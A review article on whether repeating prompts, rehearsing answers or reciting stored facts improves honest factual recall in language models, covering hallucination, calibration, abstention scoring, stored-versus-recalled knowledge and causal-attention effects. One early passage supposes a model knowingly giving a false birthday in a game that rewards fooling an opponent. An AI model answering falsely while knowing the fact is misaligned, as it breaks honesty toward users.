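# Does having a language model re-read or recite its own content improve honest recall?

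## What honest recall means for a language model

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, and training on a large body of text leaves it with many facts. When asked a question, it may give a fact correctly, fail to produce one that it has stored, or make up a name or a date. Several prompting methods try to improve recall by having the model repeat something before it answers, such as the question, some related facts, or its previous answer. This repetition could bring out knowledge the model already has, but it could also increase the model's confidence in something false, and accuracy scores alone can look much the same in both cases.

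### Tokens, weights and the context window

A language model stores facts in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while people use the model. These facts are its stored knowledge, which papers call parametric knowledge. A closed-book question is one the model must answer from stored knowledge, without documents or a search engine.

A language model receives text as tokens, which may be whole words or only a few letters. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give the example of "DEEPSEEK", which splits into D, EEP, SEE and K. They asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds the word has, and it answered 2 or 3 each time. They attribute the error partly to tokenization, since the model receives EEP as one unit rather than as separate letters.

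The context window is the stretch of tokens a model can use to choose the next one. The trigram models of the 1980s had a window of two words. Given "She lost it and was completely out of", such a model had no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind", because "She" was outside its window. Today's models have context windows that can hold whole books.

A language model generates an answer one token at a time. It runs every token in the context window through its weights, gets a probability for each possible next token, picks one, adds it to the window and repeats. Different prompts can produce different answers because the calculation starts from different tokens, but the weights stay the same. A new conversation therefore starts with no trace of the old one unless the software adds notes from it. Changing the weights takes further training, which some researchers use to move material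 from the context window into them. *Cortex* (2026), a paper on consolidating context into parametric memory, is a recent example.

### Which content is the model's own

Advice to have a model go over "its own key content" is therefore ambiguous. The content may be text in the prompt, which belongs to the model only in the loose sense that it is in the context window. It may be text the model has just written, which is in the same window. Or it may be facts in the weights, which don't appear in the window until the model writes them out. The table uses a question from a well-known factual test, "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?"

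| What "own content" means | In the example | Method that repeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Text in the prompt | The question itself | Prompt repetition: the model gets the question twice |
| Text the model has just written | Its first answer, say "Michio Sugeno" | Self-rehearsal: the model repeats or rereads that answer |
| Facts in the weights | Whatever training left behind about the award and its winners | Recitation: the model writes out related facts, then answers |

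Prompt repetition adds no information, but it can help because each token draws only on the tokens before it, and repetition lets the model process the opening words again with the rest of the prompt already in view. In one variant of self-rehearsal, developers train the model on text it produced, which changes its weights. Recitation copies content from the weights into the context window, where no label shows whether the model recalled a fact or invented it. Recitation is meant to draw on stored knowledge, but it can also add the model's own mistakes to its input.

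### Three tests of honest recall

Honest recall means that a model reports what its weights hold, with appropriate confidence, and says so when it can't recall a fact. An examiner who sees only the answers can check that they are correct, that the model's confidence in them is appropriate, and that it abstains (declines to answer) when it lacks the fact or is not certain enough of it.

Factual accuracy is an imperfect proxy for whether a model reports what its weights hold. Training text contains errors, so a model that repeats a popular misconception may have recalled it faithfully and still be marked wrong.

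A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 75% of the answers it gives at 75% confidence are right. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) measured calibration in two ways. First, they asked models to state their confidence in each answer as a percentage. Higher percentages went with higher accuracy, but the models consistently overstated their confidence. Then they asked a model each question 100 times and counted how often its most common answer came back. For o1-preview, the best calibrated of the models they tested, that frequency roughly equalled the accuracy. How much a model's answers vary can therefore be a fair signal of its uncertainty, although the confidence it states is too high.

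A well-calibrated model still needs to abstain sometimes. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, point out that a model could answer every question wrongly, with 0% confidence each time, and have no calibration error. Most people would prefer that such a model abstain.

Abstention also differs from other ways of not answering. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) scores it separately from refusals of harmful requests, because abstention is caused by uncertainty and refusal by a policy. *I-CALM* (2026) also distinguishes questions that nobody could answer as written from questions with a checkable answer that the model doesn't know. Recall is involved only when a question has a checkable answer.

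A model confabulates when it has no stored fact to draw on and presents a false answer as if it remembered it. Most papers call this hallucination, which is a wider term. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. Confabulated answers often vary like this, and *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes them as arbitrary or inconsistent from one try to the next.

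To lie about a fact, a model must know it. Suppose a model gives Einstein's birthday as 14 March whenever anyone asks plainly, but gives 15 March in a game that awards points for fooling an opponent. It can recall the date, so its answer in the game is dishonest. A lucky guess is harder to catch because it is scored as correct even though the model had nothing to recall. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the first Kalai paper, gives the example of a model that does not know someone's birthday and guesses "September 10", which has a 1-in-365 chance of being right.

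### Why accuracy alone rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues (2025) trace confabulation to two stages of training. The first is pretraining, in which a model learns to reproduce the statistics of a large body of text. They compare writing valid statements with an easier task, that of sorting valid statements from invalid ones, and prove that

error rate when generating ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting − |V|/|E| − δ.

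The sorting task uses an even mix of valid statements and random errors. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous answers to a question, and δ is a measure of miscalibration, which pretraining tends to keep small. A birthday question has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is about half a percent. Because birthdays follow no pattern, a model can sort valid birthdays from wrong ones only if the date appeared in its training text. A related result is that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

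None of this makes confabulation inevitable in a finished product. A program that looks up answers to a fixed list of questions and otherwise outputs "I don't know" never confabulates, and later training could move a language model partway toward that behavior. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual scoring encourages guessing instead. Under plain accuracy, a right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A guess with probability *p* of being right therefore scores *p* on average, which is better than abstaining whenever *p* is above 0. Of the ten prominent benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave partial credit at best.

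Their remedy is to set a confidence threshold *t*, deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer, and state the rule in the question. A guess with probability *p* of being right then has an expected score of *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*), which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. A wrong answer loses 1 point at a threshold of 0.5 and 9 points at a threshold of 0.9.

Kalai and colleagues (2026) later demonstrated the incentive on four leading models. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. This lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, but with one point deducted per error, its average score rose from 0.43 to 0.52. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the change. It is less certain how many developers choose that way. When the research group Epoch AI ran *SimpleQA Verified*, a 1,000-question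 factual test, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. Some companies evidently accept a lower accuracy score in exchange for fewer errors.

### Counting right, wrong and abstained answers

Most of these figures come from SimpleQA, a test that Wei and colleagues at OpenAI released in 2024. It has 4,326 short questions, each with a single answer that two people found independently. A second language model grades every response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, if the question is which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, "Wout Weghorst" is correct. An answer that also names Virgil van Dijk is incorrect, even if it hedges, and "I don't know" counts as not attempted.

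In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut the set to 1,000 cleaner questions (the ones Epoch AI runs) and tightened the rule on hedging. A response that lists several candidates without settling on one now counts as not attempted, so a model gains nothing by listing guesses. They also found that models with search tools score almost perfectly, so the test measures stored knowledge only when the tools are off. *Cortex* still used the same three grades in October 2026.

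The fullest public figures for current models come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark on subjects such as law, health, business and software. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right. At the start of November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score (54), Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy (68%), and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate (4%).

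Claude Fable 5.1 had a net score of 46, so it must have given about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score and its hallucination rate of 11% imply about 59 right answers and 5 wrong ones, with the rest left unanswered. Fable recalls more facts but makes far more errors, so the better choice depends on how much harm an error would do.

Changing the prompt can produce the same kind of trade-off within one model. In an invented example, a model is asked 100 questions, gets 30 right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 50. With a new prompt, it gets 38 right and 42 wrong, and abstains on 20.

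| Measure | First prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (right answers out of all questions) | 30% | 38% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 60% | 47.5% |
| F-score (harmonic mean of the two rows above) | 40% | 42.2% |
| Right minus wrong | +10 | −4 |

The new prompt raises accuracy by 8 points, which would look like an improvement if a paper reported nothing else. But the model also gives 30 more answers, and the number of wrong answers rises by 22. Accuracy on attempted questions and right minus wrong both fall, while the F-score rises. The SimpleQA paper (Wei et al.) offers the F-score as a single summary figure but acknowledges that it leaves room for guessing. In this case, any extra answer with a better than one-in-five chance of being right would raise it.

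Real models behave like this too. Kalai and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, and it got 16.0% of the questions right, got 20.8% wrong and left 63.2% unanswered. When they added an instruction to make a best guess, the figures became 21.8%, 76.7% and 1.5%. The instruction contained no facts and repeated nothing, yet accuracy rose by almost 6 points. Random guessing probably doesn't explain the whole gain, since most SimpleQA answers are dates, names and numbers that a random guess would almost never get right. The model probably had partial knowledge of some answers it had withheld. It also gave nearly ten more wrong answers for each additional right one.

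Repetition could raise accuracy in the same way, by making a model more likely to answer. A fair experiment on repetition therefore needs a comparison prompt that just asks for a best guess. Epoch AI has added such a prompt to all its runs since August 2026, telling models that they are playing "a guessing game, not a test". The models it reran had declined 15% of questions on average, and with the prompt they declined under 1%. The prompt makes it easier to compare how much different models have stored, but the scores no longer show whether a model abstains when it should.

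## Facts a model has stored but does not produce

Repeating something in a prompt doesn't change the model's weights. Repetition can therefore improve a closed-book answer only if the right answer is already stored in the weights but the plain question doesn't elicit it, or if the model misread the question the first time. Accuracy tests can't show how often the first case occurs, because the answer is marked wrong whether the model never learned the fact or can't retrieve it.

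### Separating storage from recall

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, built a test to distinguish facts missing from a model's weights ("empty shelves") from facts that are there but hard to get at ("lost keys"). The test, WikiProfile, has ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Every fact links two things in the order in which the article names them. In their running example, Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester. A direct question gives the band and asks for the club, while a reverse question does the opposite.

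Two of the ten questions test storage. In one, the model gets the article's text up to the point where the answer would appear, and continues it. In the other, a question replaces the unfinished last sentence. The text has a median length of 100 words and does not contain the answer. Four closed-book questions test recall. Two are direct and two are reverse, and each pair has one question close to the article's wording and one that is more conversational. The last four are multiple-choice versions of the recall questions.

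Thirteen models answered every question eight times without thinking and eight times with it. Thinking here means that the model writes a reasoning trace, a stretch of text that works toward the answer, before it answers. Another language model graded the answers, and each question *q* got the grade

g(*q*) = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers).

Two definitions follow from this grade:

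- A model *encodes* a fact if g(*q*) is above 0.5 on at least one of the two storage tasks, without thinking.
- A model *knows* a fact if g(*q*) is above 0.5 on all four closed-book questions.

Together they sort facts into five profiles. The last two columns give each profile's share of the facts for two of the strongest models in the study.

| Profile | In the Oasis example | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 |
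|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | The model can complete the article and answers all four questions at once | 72.2% | 61.6% |
| Recall with thinking | It can complete the article, but needs a reasoning trace to answer all four | 14.9% | 21.5% |
| Recall failure | It can complete the article, but misses at least one question even with thinking | 10.9% | 12.2% |
| Encoding failure | It can neither complete the article nor answer all four questions | 1.6% | 4.0% |
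| Inference without encoding | It cannot complete the article, yet answers all four with thinking, perhaps because it knows that Oasis came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk put on new bands there | 0.3% | 0.8% |

Gemini 3 Pro encoded 98% of the facts and GPT-5 encoded 95%. Without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 26% of the facts despite having encoded them, and GPT-5 failed to recall 34%. With thinking, those shares fell to 11% and 12%. In smaller models, missing facts account for a much larger share of failures. Gemma 3, a family of open models, failed to encode 85% of the facts at 1 billion parameters and 23% at 27 billion. Over the same range, the share of facts it had encoded but could not recall even with thinking rose from 13% to 32%. Larger models make fewer errors, but a larger share of those errors involve facts they have stored and cannot recall.

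### Rare facts and reverse questions

Recall fails more often for obscure facts. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a gap of 5 points. Among the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones, a gap of 21 points. Most of the difference for this model therefore arises after storage, although researchers had usually attributed errors on rare facts to limited storage.

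The other weakness is the reversal curse, in which a model trained on a fact in one order often cannot produce it in the other. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named it in *The Reversal Curse*, where they trained GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". When asked who the composer was, the model gave the right name 96.7% of the time. When given the name and asked for the description, it was right 0.1% of the time. The effect was milder for real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent in 79% of cases, but when given the parent, it could name the celebrity in only 33%. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son. The curse disappears when the fact is in the prompt, so a model that first writes a fact out in the familiar order can then use it in the other.

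On WikiProfile, GPT-5 recalled 83% of its encoded facts when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse. When the questions were multiple-choice, the reverse ones were easier than the direct ones for nine of the 13 models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models have stored the link in both directions and that only recall fails.

That inference may go too far. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained models on sentences about invented celebrities. When the sentences put the name first, Llama 3 8B scored 2.7% at producing the name from a description, but 78% at choosing it from four options. When the description came first, it scored 86% at producing the name and only 31% at choosing it, little better than the 25% expected from chance. Lin and colleagues also asked similar models to write down the most relevant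 fact before choosing, and the models nearly always began with a name. They seem to take each name on offer and recall its description, which requires only a link from name to description. A model could pick Oasis from a list of bands in the same way, without having stored a link from the Boardwalk to Oasis.

*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) gives another reason to doubt that all reverse failures are failures to retrieve a stored fact. The researchers trained small models to fill in blanked-out parts of a fact, which largely cures the reversal curse. When the training never blanked out the first-named item, reverse accuracy fell to zero. Inside the models that did learn the reverse, a fact and its reversal lay far apart, as if the model had stored them separately. The researchers looked only for simple linear relations, so a subtler connection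 could exist. But if large models store facts this way, some reverse failures on WikiProfile occur because the model never stored the reversed fact. The storage tasks can't rule that out, because they test only recall of the second-named item.

This may matter less for recovery than it seems. Thinking cut the gap between GPT-5's direct and reverse recall from 9 points to 2, so the model could still find most of the missing reverse answers. It may have done this by naming several bands and looking each one up in the forward direction.

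### How far the gap depends on the definitions

A hundred words of context can narrow down an answer without any recall. If the passage is about a young Manchester band, for example, only so many clubs are plausible answers. WikiProfile was designed to exclude facts that could be guessed from the passage, and thinking was turned off so that the model could not reason its way to the answer. Given the same passages, Gemma 3 1B encoded only 14% of the facts, so the passages don't simply give the answers away. But a larger model is better at inference as well as memory, which could account for part of the rise to 95–98%. Running the same task on facts too recent to be in a model's training text would measure how much the context contributes by itself.

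The test for encoding is also easier to pass than the test for knowing, since it requires one success out of two tasks rather than four out of four. GPT-5 did not directly know 35% of the facts it had encoded, but it failed on the direct questions for only 17% and on the reverse questions for 26%. Someone who asks in the usual direction will therefore meet the problem about half as often as the 35% suggests. The cutoff of 0.5 matters less. When Calderon and colleagues repeated the analysis with cutoffs up to 0.99, the strongest models still encoded nearly everything and still needed thinking for more than a tenth of the facts.

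The 95–98% figure is for facts from Wikipedia. Developers almost certainly train on Wikipedia, often with extra weight, and even its least-read pages are more prominent than much of what people ask about. A model could well have failed to store many more of the facts in a company's internal history or a local news story.

WikiProfile also measures only part of honest recall. Its grade excludes the rare cases in which the model declined to answer, so it measures accuracy among attempts and can't show whether a model admits when it fails to recall a fact.

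### What thinking recovers, and what it guesses

In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but did not directly know. A prompt to reason step by step did less for Gemma 3 27B, which has no such training: it recovered about 21%. (Why thinking helps is a question for the next sections, since part of the answer involves reciting related facts.)

Thinking also "recovered" some facts that the models had not encoded. The published share is 5–20% in the paper's text, but 5–15% in a chart caption and in *Empty shelves or lost keys?* (Calderon and Yona, 2026), a summary for general readers. The results for individual models work out to between about 4% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 19% (GPT-5-mini), so the wider range is more accurate. For the strongest models, these percentages are based on few cases. GPT-5's 17% is roughly 17 facts out of 100, and Gemini 3 Pro's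 16% is about six out of 40.

Blind guessing can't explain these successes, because the model had to answer four questions correctly most of the time, in both directions. Either the storage tasks missed a fact the model had stored, or the model worked the answer out from other things it knew. In the Oasis case, it might make an educated guess from the band's home city and what it knows about clubs there, and such a guess can come out the same way every time.

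If educated guessing works for unencoded facts, it presumably works for encoded ones too, so some of the 40–65% would be guesswork. Thinking recovered 64% of the encoded facts that GPT-5 did not directly know, against 17% of the unencoded ones. If guessing succeeded equally often in both groups, roughly a quarter of GPT-5's apparent recall would be guessing, compared with about a tenth for Gemini 2.5 Pro and over a third for GPT-5-mini. The true share could be higher, since models tend to know more about topics related to the facts they have encoded, which makes guessing easier, or lower, if the storage tasks missed many encoded facts. Either way, most of what thinking recovers seems to come from memory.

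GPT-5 still failed on 83% of its unencoded facts after thinking. Because the models rarely declined to answer, most of these failures must have included at least one wrong answer. They matter as much for honesty, since a reader who sees only a reasoning trace and a confident reply cannot tell which group the fact belongs to.

### Stored answers inside the model

All of this evidence comes from what models write. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked at what three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters compute on the way to an answer. They used about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and drew 1,000 answers to each from the model. Then they scored every answer and defined knowledge of a question as

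*K* = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs of one right and one wrong answer.

External scores use only the model's output probabilities, such as how likely the model is to produce the answer, or how likely it is to write "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The internal score comes from a probe, a simple classifier that Gekhman and colleagues trained to separate right from wrong answers using the model's hidden states (the numbers it computes between input and output). If the probe ranks right answers above wrong ones more often than any external score does, they say the model has hidden knowledge.

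The probe did better than the external scores for every model and every type of question. Its *K* was on average 40% higher than that of the best external score, with a gap ranging from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma 2 9B. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 tries. Choosing the answer the probe scored highest among those the models did produce raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have risen to 32.0% if the right answer had been added to the list whenever it was missing.

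How much of the gap reflects knowledge is open to dispute. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave a very small model 1,200 logical conclusions to check, half of them valid, and it answered "yes" to all of them. A probe distinguished valid from invalid conclusions very well, but comparing the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no" worked almost as well. Moving the cutoff between "yes" and "no" raised accuracy from 50% to 81% without access to the hidden states. This does not remove the 40% gap, because *K* depends on how answers rank, and moving the cutoff does not change the ranking.

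They also found that when models wrote answers freely, ten visible features of the answer text predicted correctness as well as probes did, or better. Probes may therefore be detecting features of the text rather than stored knowledge. One of Gekhman and colleagues' examples is open to this objection. Asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus, Gemma 2 9B strongly favored BMW, which makes an engine called the B58. The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo" first, but a rule that prefers any answer sharing a word with the question would do the same. Gekhman and colleagues chose types of question that are hard to guess, which should limit such shortcuts, and one example can't show how common they are.

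Changing the hidden states gives evidence that does not depend on reading them correctly. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) separated questions that a model consistently got right when asked plainly from those it consistently got wrong, then reworded the prompts until the model made mistakes on the first group too. Steering, which nudges the hidden states toward truthful answers, removed up to 22% of the errors on facts the model knew and less than 8% on facts it did not. That difference would make sense if steering can help a model produce a stored fact but cannot supply a missing one. Most of the errors remained, and the models made some of them with high certainty, so a model can confidently give a wrong answer even when it has stored the right one.

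### Where the answer goes wrong

Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, examined the probabilities at the moment a model begins its answer. In 16% to 47% of wrong answers, depending on the model, at least a fifth of the probability was on tokens that could begin the right answer, and the share of such answers rose with model size. In about 80% of these cases, though, the model did begin with such a token and then went wrong, for instance by answering "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". A shared first name is weak evidence that the model had stored the fact. Without these cases, 3% to 10% of all wrong answers remain.

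Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave 16 open models the first token of the right answer and let them finish it, much as psychologists prompt people with the first sound of a word. This corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on answers longer than one token. But the first token is also a clue, since someone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with P may guess Paris.

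To separate stored knowledge from guessing based on the clue, one experiment used four models and questions where the start of the right answer was not among the model's own leading candidates. It compared that start with a wrong one of the same type and similar probability, such as L for London. The models continued the right start more confidently in 60% to 67% of the questions, compared with 50% expected by chance. This suggests the models hold some information about the right answer, but the margin is modest and may partly reflect guessing from the clue.

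Finding the right start without help was much harder. Sok and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B begin its answer with each of 36 possible first characters and keep the continuation it was most confident in. The candidates included a correct answer for two-thirds of the questions, but the method helped only about as much as an ordinary search for the most probable answer. The model ranked the right start above most alternatives, but usually below the start of its own wrong answer. Repeating that wrong answer would give it the same start again.

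## Repeating the prompt

Researchers have tested prompt repetition on dozens of models since 2023. It often raises accuracy, in one case from 21% to 97%, but nearly all of these tests use questions whose answers are in the prompt or can be worked out from it. Repetition helps on these questions because of the order in which a model processes text, so there is little reason to expect it to improve recall of stored facts.

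### Causal attention

A language model computes a hidden state for every token in a prompt and updates it through a series of layers. In each layer, the attention step brings in information from other tokens. Attention is causal in most chat models, which means that a token cannot use information from later tokens. This restriction comes from training, where the model learns to predict the next token and could simply copy it if it were able to look ahead.

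One test prompt lists 50 names, beginning "Dale Lopez, Peter Sanchez, Allen Harris", and then asks "What's the 25th name?" In effect, the model processes it in this order:

1. It computes hidden states for the first name from the few words before it.
2. It does the same for each later name, drawing on the names so far. When it reaches Paul Sanchez, the 25th, nothing has yet indicated that any name's position will matter.
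3. It processes the question. The question's tokens can draw on all 50 names, but they can't change the names' hidden states.
4. It has to pick out the 25th name immediately, from states it computed before the question appeared.

If the prompt appears twice, the second list comes after the first question. When the model reaches the second "Paul Sanchez", it can use the phrase "25th name" and the complete first list, so it can identify the name it needs as it rereads the list.

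In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) tested whether causal attention causes this kind of problem. They gave 21 models of up to 9 billion parameters reading-comprehension questions, each with a passage and four answer options. Accuracy averaged 69.3% when the passage came first and 54.5% when it came last. With the passage last, the models did about as well as with no passage at all.

The models could repeat the options just as accurately in either order, so forgetting did not explain the difference in scores. Five worked examples raised accuracy by only about 3 points, so unfamiliarity with the format explained little of it. The difference came from the architecture, since BERT and similar models, whose attention runs in both directions, scored the same in both orders.

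Ok and Lee then put the passage first but blocked the options from drawing on it, and accuracy fell to 42.5%. That is lower than with the passage last, so the block probably disrupted other processing too. When the passage came last, they replaced the options' hidden states with ones computed with the passage first, which raised accuracy by 6 points. Repeating the options after the passage instead raised it by 8.2 points, more than half of the gap between the two orders.

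### Seven models, with the prompt given twice

The name list comes from *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, by Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), the main study of repeating a whole prompt. In February and March 2025 they tested seven models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, and told the models to answer without reasoning first. The tests were three multiple-choice exams, two sets of math problems and two list tasks. They ran each exam twice, once with the question first and once with the options first, for a total of ten tests per model and 70 comparisons.

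A comparison counted as a win or a loss if the difference had a p-value below 0.1 on McNemar's test, which uses only the questions answered correctly with one prompt but not the other. Repetition won 47 comparisons and lost none. That threshold is lenient, but if repetition made no difference, chance would produce only about 3.5 wins and 3.5 losses. Among the gains highlighted in the paper, the largest was on the name list, where Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite went from 21.33% to 97.33%.

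Half of the 70 comparisons favored repetition by design. Fourteen used the two list tasks that Leviathan and colleagues created to show that repetition is useful. Another 21 put the answer options first, so the model had to process them before it had the question. Even if repetition won all 35 of these, it must also have won at least 12 of the other 35, where chance would produce fewer than two wins. So the effect is not limited to contrived tasks, although gains on the exams were smaller when the question came first.

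The advantage mostly disappeared when the models reasoned step by step. Repetition then won 5 comparisons, lost 1 and tied 22. Leviathan and colleagues expected this, because a reasoning trace often begins by restating the request, which puts the restated words after the whole prompt. In Ok and Lee's tests, step-by-step reasoning similarly cut the gap between the two orders from 14.7 to 7.5 points.

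### Is it the repeated words or the extra length?

A second copy also makes the prompt longer, which gives the model more tokens to compute on before it answers. To check whether length alone could improve accuracy, Leviathan and colleagues padded the prompt with full stops until it was as long as the doubled version, and told the model to ignore them. The padding did not improve accuracy.

Which words a prompt repeats also matters. Widjaja, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *PARTREP*, developed a way to repeat only part of a prompt, because a full second copy doubles the memory the model needs for the prompt and quadruples the computation for attention. They score each token by how surprising it is,

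surprise = −log P(token | earlier tokens),

so that a token the model could easily have predicted gets a low score. Computing this exactly would take a full pass through the model, so they train a small network to predict from the hidden states partway through which tokens will score highest. The top 15% go at the end of the prompt, after the line "Pay attention to these key tokens".

On seven tests, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 66.9% with the plain prompt, 68.5% with a full second copy and 68.3% with only the selected tokens repeated. Repeating random or easily predicted tokens helped much less, so extra tokens alone don't produce the gain. The selected tokens are a scattered 15% of the words, so repeating them can't give every word a second reading in context. Part of the benefit may come from having the important words near the end, or from the instruction to attend to them.

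Work on images complicates the padding result. In *Replay Before You Reply*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models an image and a question followed by filler, then made them choose an answer using only the filler's hidden states. For a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, a block of spaces raised accuracy by 41 points over no filler, while full access to the image and question raised it by 44. The model had copied what it needed into the hidden states of the spaces. Full stops worked almost as well in that model but had no effect in the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions.

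In ordinary use, filler helped much less. Inserting a blank white image between two copies of the question raised scores on reasoning tests by 1.6 points for one model, 0.9 for another and 0.1 for the Qwen model, while spaces did less than the images that worked. The padding control therefore holds for the models and the filler that Leviathan and colleagues used, but filler is not inert in every model. (Filler inside a reasoning trace is a separate matter, which the next section takes up.)

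### Earlier and later tests

In *Re-Reading Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Xu, Tao and colleagues (2023) followed each question with the line "Read the question again:" and a second copy of the question. They tested this on 14 sets of arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic problems. One OpenAI model, davinci-003, improved in arithmetic by an average of 3.8 points when it answered directly and 2.2 points when it reasoned step by step. ChatGPT improved in 71% of the experiments but got worse in others, including a set of algebra problems where its score fell from 63.8% to 59.5%. The gains with step-by-step reasoning were larger than those Leviathan and colleagues found two years later, perhaps because newer models restate the question without being told to.

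Results on newer models fit the same pattern once we account for how much each model wrote before answering. *mmPISA-bench* (Sapenov and Savelka, 2026) used 25 questions from an international school test in 43 languages. With reasoning turned off, repeating the prompt raised GPT-5.1's score from 78.9% to 84.2%, while Claude Haiku 4.5's slipped from 87.5% to 86.6%. This may be because GPT-5.1 wrote only about 11 tokens per answer, while Claude wrote about 525 and so was reasoning in its visible reply. GPT-5.1 also reached 93.7% at its lowest reasoning setting, so reasoning helped it far more than a second copy of the prompt did. With only 25 different questions, a gain of 5 points amounts to one or two of them.

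Zhang and colleagues reran the text-only comparison in November 2026. A second copy of the prompt raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's average by 3.1 points without reasoning and by 0.7 with it. Repeating an image together with its question improved GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 by 1.1 to 1.7 points. The gain from repeating both was the same with and without reasoning in a Qwen model built for images, which can restate a question in its reasoning but can't produce a second copy of the image there.

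Adding more copies of the prompt doesn't reliably improve results further. Xu and colleagues found that accuracy on math problems peaked at two or three readings and then declined, partly because the models began repeating the question instead of answering it. Leviathan and colleagues found that three copies often worked better than two on their list tasks, where the model has a lot to keep track of, but made little difference on other tasks.

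Wang (2026), in *When More Becomes Less*, put up to 30 copies of a single noun in front of a short new sentence. Directly after the copies, each extra copy made the noun more likely to come next, until the effect leveled off. Inside the new sentence, the noun's probability rose and then fell as copies were added. In Qwen2.5-14B, it peaked at 22% with three copies and dropped to 6.5% with 30. The average probability began falling before 30 copies in 12 of 13 models. (Wang also reports a drop in all 13, but that drop is measured from each noun's own peak, so it can't be negative.) Repetition can make a word more or less likely depending on where the model is in the text, and neither effect depends on whether the word is a correct answer.

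### Copying from long prompts

Rereading should be most useful for long prompts, but it is also hardest to do well with them. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, lengthened short problems by inserting irrelevant text between the facts and the question. At 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B could still copy out the relevant text word for word in 970 of 1,000 exam problems, but its accuracy on those problems fell by 24.2%. Inserting blank space instead also lowered accuracy in many cases. A model that can find the right passage may therefore still be unable to use it.

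Widjaja and colleagues tested repetition of long prompts on RULER, a set of tasks that involve searching long texts. Repeating the full prompt raised accuracy by 1.5 points at 4,000 tokens and 2.3 points at 8,000, but made no difference at 16,000. Repeating selected words together with their neighbors still raised accuracy by about 1 point at that length.

Du and colleagues instead had the model copy out the relevant evidence, then put that evidence and the question in a new, much shorter prompt. This improved GPT-4o's results on RULER by up to 4%, but the model can't use anything it failed to copy. *ReContext* (2026) avoids that risk by keeping the full text and copying whole sentences from it to just before the question, though the input stays long.

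Models left to choose what to copy often copy too much. Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Copy Less, Ground More*, gave seven thinking models long arithmetic problems whose relevant numbers were scattered among irrelevant ones. They measured copying as the share of ten-token runs in the reasoning trace that also occurred in the prompt. On 64,000-token prompts, DeepSeek-V3.2 got 55–64% of the problems right when this share was below 40%, with traces of about 21,000 tokens. At higher shares, accuracy fell to 11% and then to zero, and the traces grew to more than 58,000 tokens.

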